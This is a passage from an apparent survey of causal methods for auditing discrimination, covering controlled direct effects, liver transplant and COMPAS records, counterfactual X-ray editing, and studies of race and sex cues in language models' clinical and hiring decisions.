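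The narrower claim withstands all five steps of the objection, but it means a non-zero CDE is no longer enough to show wrongful discrimination, since an admissions program could also have a non-zero CDE of attached earlobes. To explain why the effect of sex is worse, an auditor has to refer to the place of women in society, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say. A CDE of zero shows only that the decision maker did not respond to that entry. These limits seem acceptable for an audit, as long as the auditor does not return to the wider claim when summarising the results.

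### Modelling the category and its parts separately

Mossé and colleagues try to keep the stronger claim that race or sex itself causes worse treatment. They think the problem comes from putting a category and its constituents into one causal model. In their example, someone trains a bird to peck at anything red. One model of the bird has a variable for exact shades, such as crimson and cyan, and a simpler model has a variable for red or blue. A rule they call an alignment matches each shade to its colour. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, but we can still say that redness causes the pecking. The simpler model is accurate if every change of shade that turns the object from red to blue has the same effect on the bird.

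Race works the same way on their account. A detailed model contains features such as appearance, ancestry, name and education, a simpler model contains race, and the alignment specifies which combinations of details make up which race. Changing race means changing some of these details. This answers the claim that causal models cannot represent constitutive relations, and it requires researchers to write down what they think the category includes.

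The Berkeley figures show, however, why the accuracy condition is hard to meet. If "sex" in the simple model covers only the entry on the application form, changing it from man to woman raises the chance of admission by an estimated 4 points on average. If it also covers the departments that men and women typically choose, the same change lowers the chance by 14 points, assuming that nothing else differs between the applicants. An alignment that allowed both kinds of change would fail the condition because they have opposite effects, so someone has to choose between them. Mossé and colleagues accept that their method still requires such normative judgments and claim only that it makes them explicit.

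### Choosing what to hold fixed

Holding department fixed treats an applicant's choice of department as a fair reason for a different chance of admission. This makes sense for an audit of one department's committee, which didn't decide who would apply. It makes less sense for an audit of the whole university, because the university influences how many students each department can take.

In the example with engineering and English, suppose instead that engineering doesn't penalise women, and that half of its applicants of each sex are strong in mathematics. Each department then admits men and women at equal rates, 50 per cent in engineering and 30 per cent in English. If the university moves 100 places from English to engineering and the applicants stay the same, engineering admits 60 per cent and English 20 per cent. The overall rate rises from 46 to 52 per cent for men and falls from 34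 to 28 per cent for women. The gap doubles from 12 to 24 points, but there is still no difference within either department. An auditor who holds department fixed therefore assumes from the start that the complaint doesn't cover how places are allocated.

*Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a salary classifier that raises the same issue. Its inputs are race, education and suburb. Among six highly educated people, it predicts a high salary for the three in suburb A, two white and one Black, and a low salary for the three in suburb B, one white and two Black. Changing only a person's race doesn't change the prediction. But the classifier predicts a high salary for two of the three white people and only one of the three Black people, and Xu and colleagues call it discriminatory because suburb should be irrelevant to salary.

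They attribute the zero to collider bias, because race and salary both influence where people live. That would be a good reason not to compare actual salaries within suburbs, but it doesn't apply to the classifier's output, because a prediction doesn't influence where anyone already lives. The CDE of race on the prediction really is zero, and suburb is a proxy for race. The choice between the two verdicts depends on whether suburb is a legitimate reason for a different salary, and a person has to decide that. Xu and colleagues assign the decision to a regulator, whose policy lists the factors that may affect the outcome. The company being audited then can't make a difference disappear by adding another input and asking the auditor to hold it fixed.

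## Liver transplants: estimating the effect from records when the causal graph is unknown

At Berkeley, the dispute was mostly about whether to hold one variable, the choice of department, fixed. Medical records contain many more variables, and researchers may not know which of them affected a decision. In the United States, whether a patient on the waiting list gets a donor liver depends on national policy, which organs become available nearby, and whether surgeons and patients accept each offer. The journalists could submit invented people to Rotterdam's fraud model, but an auditor can't do that with liver patients. The auditor has only records of past patients, and nobody has a complete causal graph of the variables in them.

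*Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (Maasch, Gan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this situation called local discovery for direct discrimination (LD3). LD3 searches the records for the direct causes of a decision and checks whether the protected attribute is one of them. It also lists variables to hold fixed when estimating the attribute's effect.

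### The weighted CDE

The CDE can differ from one setting of the mediators to another, so Maasch and colleagues average it:

weighted CDE = Σₘ CDE(m) × P(m).

Here m is a combination of values of the mediators that directly affect the outcome, and P(m) is the share of the population with those values. This is a form of the average CDE. With records alone, an auditor has to estimate each term by comparing groups of people:

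CDE(m) = Σₛ (E[Y | x, s, m] − E[Y | x₀, s, m]) × P(s),

where s is a combination of values of the confounders.

Maasch and colleagues call the weighted CDE a qualitative indicator of direct discrimination. If its true value isn't zero, the attribute must be a direct cause of the outcome. But the size of the weighted CDE depends on the weights, and it can be zero even when the attribute is a direct cause, because opposite effects can cancel. LD3 therefore also reports the structural direct criterion, which is 1 if the attribute is a direct cause and 0 if it isn't.

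Maasch and colleagues chose the CDE over the NDE because it needs fewer assumptions. If sex influences body size, and body size affects both a patient's urgency score and the choice of organ, ordinary records can still determine the CDE but not the NDE. The simple formula above may be biased in this case, but the researchers assume that it isn't.

### Which variables to hold fixed

A set of variables is a valid adjustment set if, among people with the same values of these variables, any remaining link between the attribute and the outcome is the effect of interest. For the CDE, the set must block every indirect path from the attribute to the outcome, remove confounding between the attribute and the outcome and between the mediators and the outcome, and avoid creating a false link through a collider.

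The direct causes of the outcome, apart from the attribute itself, form a valid adjustment set. If the records contain no consequences of the outcome, every indirect path between the attribute and the outcome reaches the outcome through one of these causes, so holding them fixed blocks the path.

Under LD3's assumptions, an auditor could also hold every recorded variable fixed, but the estimate would be less precise. In one simulation by Maasch and colleagues, this made the variance of the estimates about eight to ten times as high. In another, with 1,000 records, the average estimate was −0.01, compared with 0.35 when they held only the direct causes fixed.

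### How LD3 finds the direct causes

LD3 uses conditional independence tests, which check whether two variables are still related among cases that share the same values of certain other variables. Suppose the records contain sex, whether the patient got a liver, and five other variables. Unknown to the auditor, sex affects height and the number of pregnancies, height affects weight, weight and region affect who gets a liver, and birth month affects nothing. The auditor wants to know whether sex also affects the decision directly.

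1. Birth month is unrelated to sex and to getting a liver, so LD3 drops it.
2. The number of pregnancies is related to getting a liver, but not among patients of the same sex. LD3 drops it too.
3. Region is unrelated to sex overall, but becomes related to it among patients with the same outcome. This is collider bias, and here it is useful, because it shows that region affects the decision independently of sex. LD3 sets region aside for step 5.
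4. Height and weight remain. LD3 tests each one with sex, region and the other held fixed. Height is no longer related to the decision once weight is fixed, so LD3 drops height and keeps weight.
5. With sex and weight fixed, region is still related to the decision, so LD3 keeps it.
6. Finally, LD3 tests whether sex is related to getting a liver among patients of the same weight. If it is, LD3 classifies sex as a direct cause.

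The adjustment set is weight and region. The first three steps take at most four tests per variable, steps 4 and 5 together take at most one more per variable, and step 6 takes one in total. With k variables, LD3 needs at most 5k + 1 tests. The established PC algorithm, which tries to recover the whole graph, tests pairs of variables while holding many different sets of other variables fixed, and in the worst case the number of tests grows exponentially with k.

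LD3 requires the records to include every direct cause of the decision, but other variables can be hidden. For example, childhood poverty can be missing if it affects the decision only through recorded variables such as education and insurance.

To test this condition, Maasch and colleagues simulated 18 variables with a true direct effect of 1.25 and hid one variable at a time. The estimate barely changed when the hidden variable was not a direct cause, but it rose to about 1.7 when they hid either of two confounders that were direct causes. LD3 correctly classified the attribute as a direct cause in every run. However, the true effect was never zero, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a hidden cause would make LD3 find a direct effect where none exists.

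### Sex and liver transplants

The liver study used US records of adults who were waiting for a whole liver from a deceased donor or had received one. There were 21,101 patients in 2017–2019, 36 per cent of them women, and 22,807 in 2020–2022. The outcome was whether the patient got a liver. The other 16 variables were recorded when the patient joined the list, and included the MELD score, which measures how severe the liver disease is. The table shows the results for 2017–2019 with a significance threshold of 0.01. LDECC is another method that searches only part of the graph.

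| Method | Variables held fixed | Effect of sex, percentage points (95% interval) | Tests | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD3 | MELD score, age, region, exception status, exception type, diagnosis, weight, education, ethnicity | 3.3 (1.6 to 4.9) | 75 | 0.1 |
| LDECC | Payment method | 4.9 (3.2 to 6.5) | 3,303 | 20 |
| PC | Education, blood type | 4.6 (3.0 to 6.3) | 35,943 | 237 |
| No adjustment | None | 4.9 (3.3 to 6.6) | – | – |

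LD3's estimate was 2.5 points with a threshold of 0.05. For 2020–2022, it was 3.2 points at both thresholds. All three methods classified sex as a direct cause in both periods. Maasch and colleagues don't state whether a positive estimate means an advantage for men or for women, though earlier research they cite found that women had less access to transplants.

LD3's adjustment set is much more believable than its rivals' because the allocation policy does use MELD scores, age, region and exceptions. PC's output also wrongly implied that a patient's weight influences their sex. The difference in speed matters less, since even the slowest run took under nine minutes and an auditor may need only one run.

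Still, LD3 probably missed some causes. It kept blood type in only one of four runs, although the organ has to be compatible with the patient's blood type. It never kept height, which Allen, Heimbach and colleagues linked in 2018 to women's reduced access to transplants. The men in the 2017–2019 records were on average 14 centimetres taller than the women. If height directly affects who gets a liver, for instance because surgeons match the organ to the patient's size, some of the 3.3 points is an effect of height.

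The independence tests may explain these omissions. In step 4, LD3 holds almost all the remaining variables fixed at once. Ten variables with three categories each have 59,049 combinations, far more than the number of patients, so most combinations would contain no patients and the test could easily miss a real link. On simulated data about grape production, LD3 found 95 per cent of the direct causes with 1,000 records but only 55 per cent with 250. NOTEARS, a competing method, found 70 per cent with 250.

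An unsuitable test can also create a false effect. The study used chi-squared tests, which compare categories, so an auditor using them must group measurements such as weight into bands. The men in a band will usually be somewhat heavier than the women, and this remaining difference can look like an effect of sex. Other tests detect only linear relationships and may miss a cause whose effect rises and then falls.

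Some causes are missing from the records. The variables describe patients when they joined the list, but patients' condition changes while they wait. If women's condition changed differently from men's, or if surgeons turned down more offers for women, the estimated direct effect of sex would include the resulting difference. The records also omit people whom doctors never put on the list. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (2025) addresses this kind of sample selection and applies its method to disparities in liver transplant listing. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2026) presents an algorithm that searches for direct causes in data with both hidden variables and selection bias.

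An auditor who holds the MELD score fixed also assumes that it measures illness equally well in men and women. Since July 2023, the score's formula has included the patient's sex. In newer records, the auditor would count this use of sex as an indirect effect when holding the score fixed, but as a direct effect when holding the laboratory results fixed instead.

### Race and COMPAS scores

The second study is a useful check on the method because more is known about how the decision was made. Maasch and colleagues applied LD3 to ProPublica's records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. Black defendants scored 1.63 points higher on average on the ten-point COMPAS scale. LD3 held age, prior offences, charge severity and juvenile felonies fixed at all three thresholds, and added sex and juvenile misdemeanours at the loosest. After these adjustments, the estimated effect of race was 0.66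 to 0.70 points, and LD3 classified race as a direct cause every time.

However, race isn't in the published COMPAS formula, and the data are missing most of the questionnaire answers, so they don't meet LD3's requirement that every direct cause be recorded. If the published formula is accurate, the 0.7 points come from the missing answers and LD3's classification is wrong. Maasch and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved variables could explain part of the effect. The liver estimate could be wrong for the same reason, and there is no published formula to check it against. The liver estimate is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that anyone treated two otherwise identical patients differently.

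The estimates of race's effect on actual rearrest within two years were below 1 percentage point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the yes-or-no criterion was 0 at the strictest threshold and 1 at the other two, so LD3's two indicators disagreed. LDECC's estimate for the COMPAS score rose from 0.71 to 1.56 points at the loosest threshold, where it held only the seriousness of the charge fixed. On average, the rival methods took 46 times as long as LD3.

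### When the records can't determine the effect

LD3 assumes that no recorded variable is a consequence of the decision. This is reasonable for records made when a patient joins a waiting list, but a bank might update a customer's file after refusing a loan. Loranchet and Assaad (2025), in *Local Markov Equivalence for PC-Style Local Causal Discovery*, don't make this assumption. They try to infer the direction of each link from the data.

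The data often can't determine the direction of a causal link. Suppose A and C are related, but not among cases with the same value of B. Then A may cause B and B cause C, C may cause B and B cause A, or B may cause both. All three graphs fit the data equally well. If there are no hidden common causes, an auditor who has only the independences in the data can compute the CDE if and only if those independences determine the direction of every link to the outcome.

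Loranchet and Assaad's algorithm, LocPC-CDE, starts from the outcome, finds the variables linked to it, and then looks at their neighbours, moving outwards until it has determined the direction of each link to the outcome. It stops early if it can prove that further searching won't help, and reports that the records don't determine the CDE. An auditor who sees only outputs can't get that answer from LD3. But LocPC-CDE assumes that there are no hidden common causes, which is a stronger assumption than LD3's.

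In simulations with 5,000 records, LocPC-CDE usually needed the fewest tests, and it nearly always correctly reported that the CDE could be computed when the data determined it. But when the data didn't determine the CDE, every method correctly reported this less than half the time, so a report that the CDE can be computed is weak evidence that it can. Loranchet and Assaad also tried the methods on health data from 101 French departments. LocPC-CDE and PC both identified chronic kidney disease and vascular disease as causes of diabetes, although doctors usually regard these as complications of diabetes. Loranchet and Assaad say that such limited data can't establish causes.

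They also warn that the confidence interval can be misleading if an auditor uses the same records to choose the adjustment set and to estimate the effect. This applies to LD3 too. A simple remedy is to use half the records for each task.

### Auditing a ranking

Sometimes the only output is an ordered list, such as job candidates from best to worst. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) developed CONDOR, a test for this case, in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*. The auditor needs the ranking, the relevant inputs and the protected attributes, but not the underlying scores.

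CONDOR measures how similar each pair of people is in rank, in protected attributes and in relevant inputs. It removes the part of the rank and attribute similarities that the input similarities predict, then measures how strongly the remainders are related, on a scale from 0 to 1. To judge whether the result could be due to chance, it generates 1,000 artificial versions of the protected attributes, using a model that predicts them from the relevant inputs. If at most 5 per cent of these versions score as high as the real data, the auditor concludes that the ranking depends on the attribute in a way the relevant inputs don't explain.

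A second test checks whether the attribute is related to the ranking with nothing held fixed. Ferrara and colleagues interpret the two results together.

| Related overall? | Related with inputs fixed? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No influence |
| Yes | No | Indirect influence, through the inputs |
| Yes | Yes | Direct influence |
| No | Yes | Causally impossible |

The last combination can occur if a direct and an indirect effect cancel out, as those of sex partly did in Rotterdam. An auditor who gets this result should look for such effects rather than dismiss it as an error. The third interpretation holds only if the data include every relevant input that the ranking used, so CONDOR could be wrong about COMPAS in the same way as LD3.

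Unlike an average CDE, CONDOR can detect an attribute that helps some people and harms others. But its score doesn't show who benefits or by how many places, and scores from different datasets can't be compared, so an auditor still needs another method to measure the effect.

Ferrara and colleagues tested CONDOR on rankings that mixed relevant inputs and protected attributes in known proportions. When they used random noise as the protected attribute, CONDOR correctly found no link, while two rival tests reported one. On the COMPAS records, none of the methods found any influence when the protected attributes had less than half the weight in the ranking. Any weight above zero is a direct influence by construction, although Ferrara and colleagues call these results correct. A finding of no influence therefore does not prove that the ranking ignores race or sex.

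## Medical images and case notes: changing race or sex when it is not a column of data

Unlike the liver researchers, an auditor of a diagnostic model can usually query it. But a chest X-ray is a grid of brightness values with no column for race or sex, though it may still contain that information. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to distinguish real X-rays of Black, white and Asian patients, two groups at a time, and the networks reached an area under the curve of at least 0.96. People can't do this by eye, and researchers don't know exactly how the networks do it. A classifier that detects disease could therefore respond to race as well, and an auditor can't test this by changing an entry in a table.

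An auditor can edit the X-ray to resemble one from a patient of another race. If the model also takes text as input, the auditor can instead leave the image unchanged and edit the patient's written description.

### Counterfactual invariance

Ma and colleagues treat an image as the output of an unknown function g(a, z), where a is the patient's self-reported race and z is everything else, such as anatomy and imaging conditions. They call a classifier f counterfactually invariant to race if its expected prediction is the same for every race at any given z. For a classifier without a random component, this means that

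f(g(a′, z)) − f(g(a, z)) = 0

for every z and every pair of races. The left side is the CDE of race on the prediction, so invariance is the same strict requirement as Galhotra and colleagues' causal fairness. The difference is that nobody knows g or observes z. Ma and colleagues train an image editor to approximate both:

1. An encoder compresses the X-ray into a shorter list of numbers.
2. A second network shifts these numbers in whatever direction makes race hardest to predict from them.
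3. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, produces a new list for the requested race.
4. A decoder turns the new list into an X-ray.

The editor passed several checks. On one dataset, a small network could predict race from the numbers with an area under the curve of 0.89 before step 2 and 0.52 after. A separate classifier recognised the requested race in 89 to 94 per cent of the edited images. Another network, trained to distinguish edited images from real ones, did only slightly better than chance (0.54 to 0.58). This last check used only healthy patients, so it didn't test whether the editor preserves signs of disease.

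### The test and its results

To test a classifier, Ma and colleagues generate three versions of each X-ray, one for each race, and run the classifier on all of them. They then use a paired t-test to compare a quantity calculated from one version with the same quantity combined over all three. The printed formula adds the three values without averaging them, so even a classifier that ignored race would fail the test, but their program presumably takes the average.

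They also tried a simpler test with ImageCFGen, an image editor from *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020). The test subtracts the classifier's output for the edited image from its output for a reconstruction of the original, then checks whether the mean difference is zero. This mean estimates the average CDE, so positive and negative effects can cancel out. Using a reconstruction instead of the original is sensible because any damage from compressing and rebuilding the image then affects both outputs.

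Ma and colleagues first trained 1,000 classifiers on simulated data, where they could calculate how often changing the attribute changed each classifier's expected prediction. Their test flagged 96.1 per cent of the classifiers whose expected prediction changed in more than a fifth of cases. It also flagged 22.0 per cent of the others, which they count as false alarms. Some of these flags may be correct, though, because a classifier whose expected prediction changes in 10 per cent of cases still depends on the attribute.

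They then trained 100 classifiers on each of two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, to detect five conditions, including an enlarged heart and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). On CheXpert, the test flagged 96.3 per cent of the strongly biased classifiers and 15.3 per cent of the least biased ones. On MIMIC-CXR, it flagged 95.7 and 14.7 per cent. For pleural effusion, neither collection had any classifiers in the least biased group. Tests that compared groups' rates of positive predictions were less consistent and often missed clearly biased classifiers.

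The results on real X-rays are weaker evidence than those on simulated data. No real X-ray shows the same patient as a different race, so Ma and colleagues used their own model's representation of the images to judge how biased each classifier was. An error in that model could affect both the test and the standard they checked it against. The percentages also describe classifiers trained for the experiment, not systems used in hospitals. They don't include the size of any effect, and with enough images a t-test can detect a difference too small to matter to patients.

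### When the editor changes more than race

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one classifier predicts pleural effusion with probability 0.10 + 0.60s + 0.05a, where s is how visible the fluid is, from 0 to 1, and a is 1 for Black patients and 0 for white patients. A second classifier uses the same formula without the 0.05a term. The original X-ray is from a white patient with s = 0.5.

| Image | Classifier that uses race | Classifier that ignores race |
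|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Only race edited | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Race edited, fluid faded to s = 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

A perfect editor gives the correct CDEs, +0.05 for the biased classifier and 0 for the fair one. An editor that also fades the fluid gives −0.01 and −0.06, so the auditor would conclude that the biased classifier hardly responds to race and that the fair one discriminates. Each incorrect result is the sum of the CDE of race and the classifier's proper response to fainter fluid, and the auditor can't separate the two without measuring s in both images. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts could make their test reject a fair model or accept an unfair one.

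Image editors do make changes that the user didn't request. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, identify one cause as a common setting that controls how strongly an image should match its description. The setting applies to every attribute at once, so if a user asks only for a change of sex and turns the setting up, the editor may also exaggerate the patient's disease. They propose separate settings for the attributes that should change and those that shouldn't, which requires a causal graph to sort them. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that a rival editor altered patients' anatomy when its users changed sex or pleural effusion. Changing a patient's sex should change some anatomy, so the auditor has to decide how much of the change belongs to sex.

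Other image editors are designed to let disease change with the edited attribute. In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023), the causal graph includes an effect of age on pleural effusion, so making a patient older can add fluid. The edit then gives a total effect of age rather than the CDE.

Edited images are hard to check because race and sex are not recorded in them as separate values that can be read directly. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) describes a check that uses other trained predictors to estimate whether an edit had its intended effect, but those predictors make errors too. It would be safer to have radiologists grade the disease in both versions without knowing which one is edited, and to drop any pair whose grades differ. Ma and colleagues also recommend that clinicians inspect the images.

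### Changing the label and keeping the image

In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026), Saravi, Winkler and colleagues varied only the patient's stated race and sex, leaving the images unedited. They sent 705 panoramic dental X-rays to three commercial models that read both images and text: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each X-ray came with a description of the same invented patient, who was 42, had private insurance and had felt intermittent pain in the back teeth for three weeks. Ten versions of the description combined five racial or ethnic labels with two sexes. An eleventh listed both race and sex as "Not stated", and a twelfth omitted both fields. The models produced 25,380 assessments in total in March 2026.

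The comparison measures the effect of stating race and sex in words, not any response to signs of them in the X-ray. The table shows how often adding a race and a sex changed the answer given when both were "Not stated".

| Answer that changed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3.2% | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| Treatment plan | 4.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| Type of referral | 3.8% | 6.2% | 1.9% |
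| Whether to refer to a specialist | 0.5% | 5.9% | 0.0% |

These flip rates compare a stated identity with no stated identity, rather than one group with another. A model could change 14 per cent of its diagnoses for every group. Claude's rate ranged from 12.0 per cent for white patients to 15.5 per cent for Hispanic patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

Saravi and colleagues also compared the groups directly. On a five-point scale, Claude's prognosis was 0.055 points worse for Black patients than for white patients and 0.043 points better for women than for men. GPT-5.4 recommended treatment that was 0.052 points more invasive for Hispanic patients than for white patients, and showed no effect of sex. Gemini's recommended treatment was 0.026 points more invasive for Black patients and 0.015 points less invasive for women. Saravi and colleagues call such shifts too small for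 a clinician to notice in one patient. However, a prognosis can change only by whole categories, so an average shift of 0.055 means roughly five or six more patients in every hundred get a prognosis one category worse.

Saravi and colleagues didn't compare the changed answers with experts' judgments, so we don't know whether they were better or worse. With no race or sex stated, Gemini and GPT-5.4 diagnosed impacted teeth in about 84 per cent of the X-rays, while Claude did so in 2.6 per cent and usually diagnosed deep decay, so at most one of these two sets of diagnoses can have been right.

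When the race and sex fields were removed instead of being marked "Not stated", GPT-5.4 changed how invasive its recommended treatment was for 78 of the 705 X-rays, or 11 per cent. Adding an actual race and sex changed it in only 8.2 per cent of comparisons, so the way the prompt left out this information mattered at least as much as the patient's race and sex. Saravi and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so it is unknown how many of these answers would have changed if the same prompt had been run again.

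### How often answers change when nothing changes

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had language models make a series of clinical decisions about a patient and measured how often the decisions differed between identical runs. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times with identical text and recorded six yes-or-no decisions. For their main model, 8.7 per cent of pairs of identical runs disagreed. The rate was 2.2 per cent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent.

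Setting the temperature to zero, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words, eliminated differences between answers to a repeated query in three of four models run locally. A model on a commercial server still gave different answers in 2.3 per cent of comparisons. Saravi and colleagues also used temperature zero, but a repeated query might still have returned a different diagnosis.

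Subtracting this baseline from the flip rate can greatly understate the effect of race or sex. Suppose a model admits a patient to hospital in 30 per cent of runs if the note contains the word "man" and in 40 per cent if it contains "woman" instead, so the direct effect is 10 percentage points. If the auditor runs each version once, the two answers differ with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. Two runs of the "man" version differ with probability 0.42 and two runs of the "woman" version with probability 0.48, so the average baseline is 0.45. Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves only 1 percentage point.

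Bellibatlu and colleagues prove the general rule for a yes-or-no decision:

expected flip rate = average baseline + (direct effect)².

A flip rate no higher than the baseline is therefore poor evidence of no effect. The auditor should count the flips in each direction. In 1,000 pairs from the example, about 280 would change from no admission to admission and 180 the other way, and the difference of 100 gives the 10-point effect. Random variation alone would produce about equal numbers in each direction. For the same reason, the differences between groups in the dental study are more informative than its change rates. Finding opposite effects in different patients still requires running each case repeatedly.

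### Advice on pain relief

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) measured a baseline for every model they tested. Their November 2026 audit covers 17 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families and a few others. Some ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 24 configurations. Studies of human care have found that doctors give less pain relief to Black and Hispanic patients than to white patients. In one emergency department, 45 per cent of women and 56 per cent of men with similar pain received an opioid.

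The models assessed six short emergency cases that Young and Matthews wrote with a language model's help. Seventeen configurations also answered 50 clinician-written cases from an earlier dataset, Q-Pain. Each case appeared with eight identities (four races and two sexes), which the text either stated or suggested only through a name. Young and Matthews compared every identity with a white man in the same case, using the same random seed where the provider allowed it. They analysed 58,080 responses in the main study.

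In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the four models mostly copied it, two of them every time. Race and sex then had almost no effect on the models' ratings, but this was uninformative because the answer was already in the text. Young and Matthews replaced the patient's rating with a description of the patient's behavior.

In the main study, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correcting for the total number of comparisons. Six were significant when the correction counted only the comparisons within a single model. All six were on the Q-Pain cases with race and sex stated, and all were in the same direction.

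| Model | Patient compared with a white man | Outcome | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, no reasoning | Black man | Pain rating, 0–10 | +0.15 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning | Black man | Pain rating, 0–10 | +0.15 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning | Black man | Opioid offered | +10 points | 4 to 18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning | Black woman | Opioid offered | +10 points | 3 to 17 |
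| gpt-oss 120B, low effort | Black woman | Pain rating, 0–10 | +0.16 | 0.07 to 0.25 |
| Beam 501B | Black woman | Pain rating, 0–10 | +0.17 | 0.08 to 0.27 |

When race was stated, 15 of the 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher than white patients', by a median of 0.03 points. When names indicated race instead, the median was 0.02. Differences in pain ratings between women and men had no consistent direction. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated white women's pain 0.09 points lower than white men's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

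Changing the patient's identity altered an answer more often than repeating the same prompt with another seed did, but only by a median of half a percentage point. This comparison can understate differences between groups. DeepSeek with reasoning offered opioids to Black patients about 10 percentage points more often than to white men, yet its decision differed in 8.1 per cent of pairs with different identities, compared with 7.0 per cent of identical repeats.

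Differences between models were much larger. The share of responses that recommended the high opioid dose for a white man ranged from 6 to 93 per cent across models. Moving one model, Gemma 3 12B, from a local computer to a commercial server raised its share by about 25 percentage points, though the numerical precision and the software also changed. An audit of one installation of a model may therefore not apply to another.

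Young and Matthews list several limits. They used one wording of the prompt, asked for short structured answers, and tested only in English. They didn't register their hypotheses in advance, and no clinician reviewed the six emergency cases. In all 50 Q-Pain cases the expert's answer was the low dose, so the cases can't be used to test whether a model withholds opioids when it should. Nine of the 17 configurations offered white men an opioid at least 95 per cent of the time, so any other group could hardly be offered one more often. The opioid results are also less precise than the pain ratings. In the first study, with four models and six cases, differences of up to about 20 percentage points remain possible.

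### When a direct effect is warranted

Nothing in those cases gives a doctor a reason to offer more opioids to a Black patient than to a white one with the same symptoms. But some medical formulas use race or sex deliberately. The best-known example estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. For the same creatinine level, age and sex, the 2009 CKD-EPI equation gave Black patients an estimate 1.159 times that of other patients. A 2021 revision removed race and kept age and sex. The table gives both estimates for a patient aged 60 with a creatinine level of 3.5 mg/dL, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface. Lower numbers mean worse function.

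| Patient | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| Man, not Black | 17.9 | 19.2 |
| Man, Black | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Woman, not Black | 13.5 | 14.3 |
| Woman, Black | 15.6 | 14.3 |

In the United States, adults can start accumulating waiting time for a donor kidney when this estimate falls to 20 or below. Under the 2009 equation, the man in the table would have qualified if he were white but not if he were Black. The revision reduced the CDE of race to zero, but the CDE of being a woman is still −4.8 for this patient, a larger effect than race had before the revision. An auditor reading the formula could miss this because the multiplier for women is 1.012. The formula also uses a lower reference level for women's creatinine, and the two together reduce the estimate by 25 per cent.

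The argument for the race term was that it made estimates more accurate. In the studies behind the 2009 equation, Black participants had higher measured kidney function, on average, than others with the same creatinine, age and sex. If an equation underestimates kidney function, a doctor may give too low a dose of a cancer drug, withhold a diabetes drug or turn down a willing kidney donor. In the study that introduced the 2021 equation, the old equation overestimated function by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Removing the race term eliminated the direct effect of race but widened the gap between the groups' errors from about 3 units to more than 7.

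Opponents of the term pointed out that race is a social category, that a yes-or-no entry can't describe people of mixed ancestry, and that nobody had established why creatinine levels differed by race. Muscle mass was the usual explanation, but a doctor can assess that by examining the patient. Opponents also objected that overestimates of kidney function could delay referrals or transplants for Black Americans, who have much higher rates of kidney failure than white Americans.

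Much of this applies to sex as well, since a muscular woman may have more creatinine than a slight man. But the link between sex and muscle is better established, and leaving sex out would cause larger errors. The MELD score for liver patients now includes sex, which earlier versions left out.

Whether a direct effect is warranted therefore depends on accuracy, on whether doctors could measure the underlying cause instead, and on who is harmed when the estimate is wrong. For kidney function, a partial substitute is a blood test for cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. Equations that omit race are more accurate when they combine cystatin C with creatinine, and their errors differ less between Black patients and others. The Finnish tribunal asked the lender for something similar.

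A test of counterfactual invariance would flag the 2021 equation for using sex just as it would flag an X-ray classifier for using race. Bellibatlu and colleagues deal with this by listing, before an audit, which attributes may affect which decisions and in which direction. Writing the list first also stops an auditor from inventing a medical reason for a difference after seeing it.

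## Résumé screening by language models: changing only the applicant's name

In some of their cases, Young and Matthews indicated a patient's race through a name instead of stating it. Hiring studies usually do the same, because a résumé nearly always has a name but seldom states the applicant's race or sex. Economists first used names to test employers, and researchers now use them to test language models that screen résumés.

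### Paired applications to employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with invented résumés. They randomly gave half the résumés very White-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and the other half very African-American-sounding names, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. Applicants with White-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African-American-sounding names about 15, according to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

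Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger experiment, sending more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with White names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names, an estimated gap of 2.1 percentage points.

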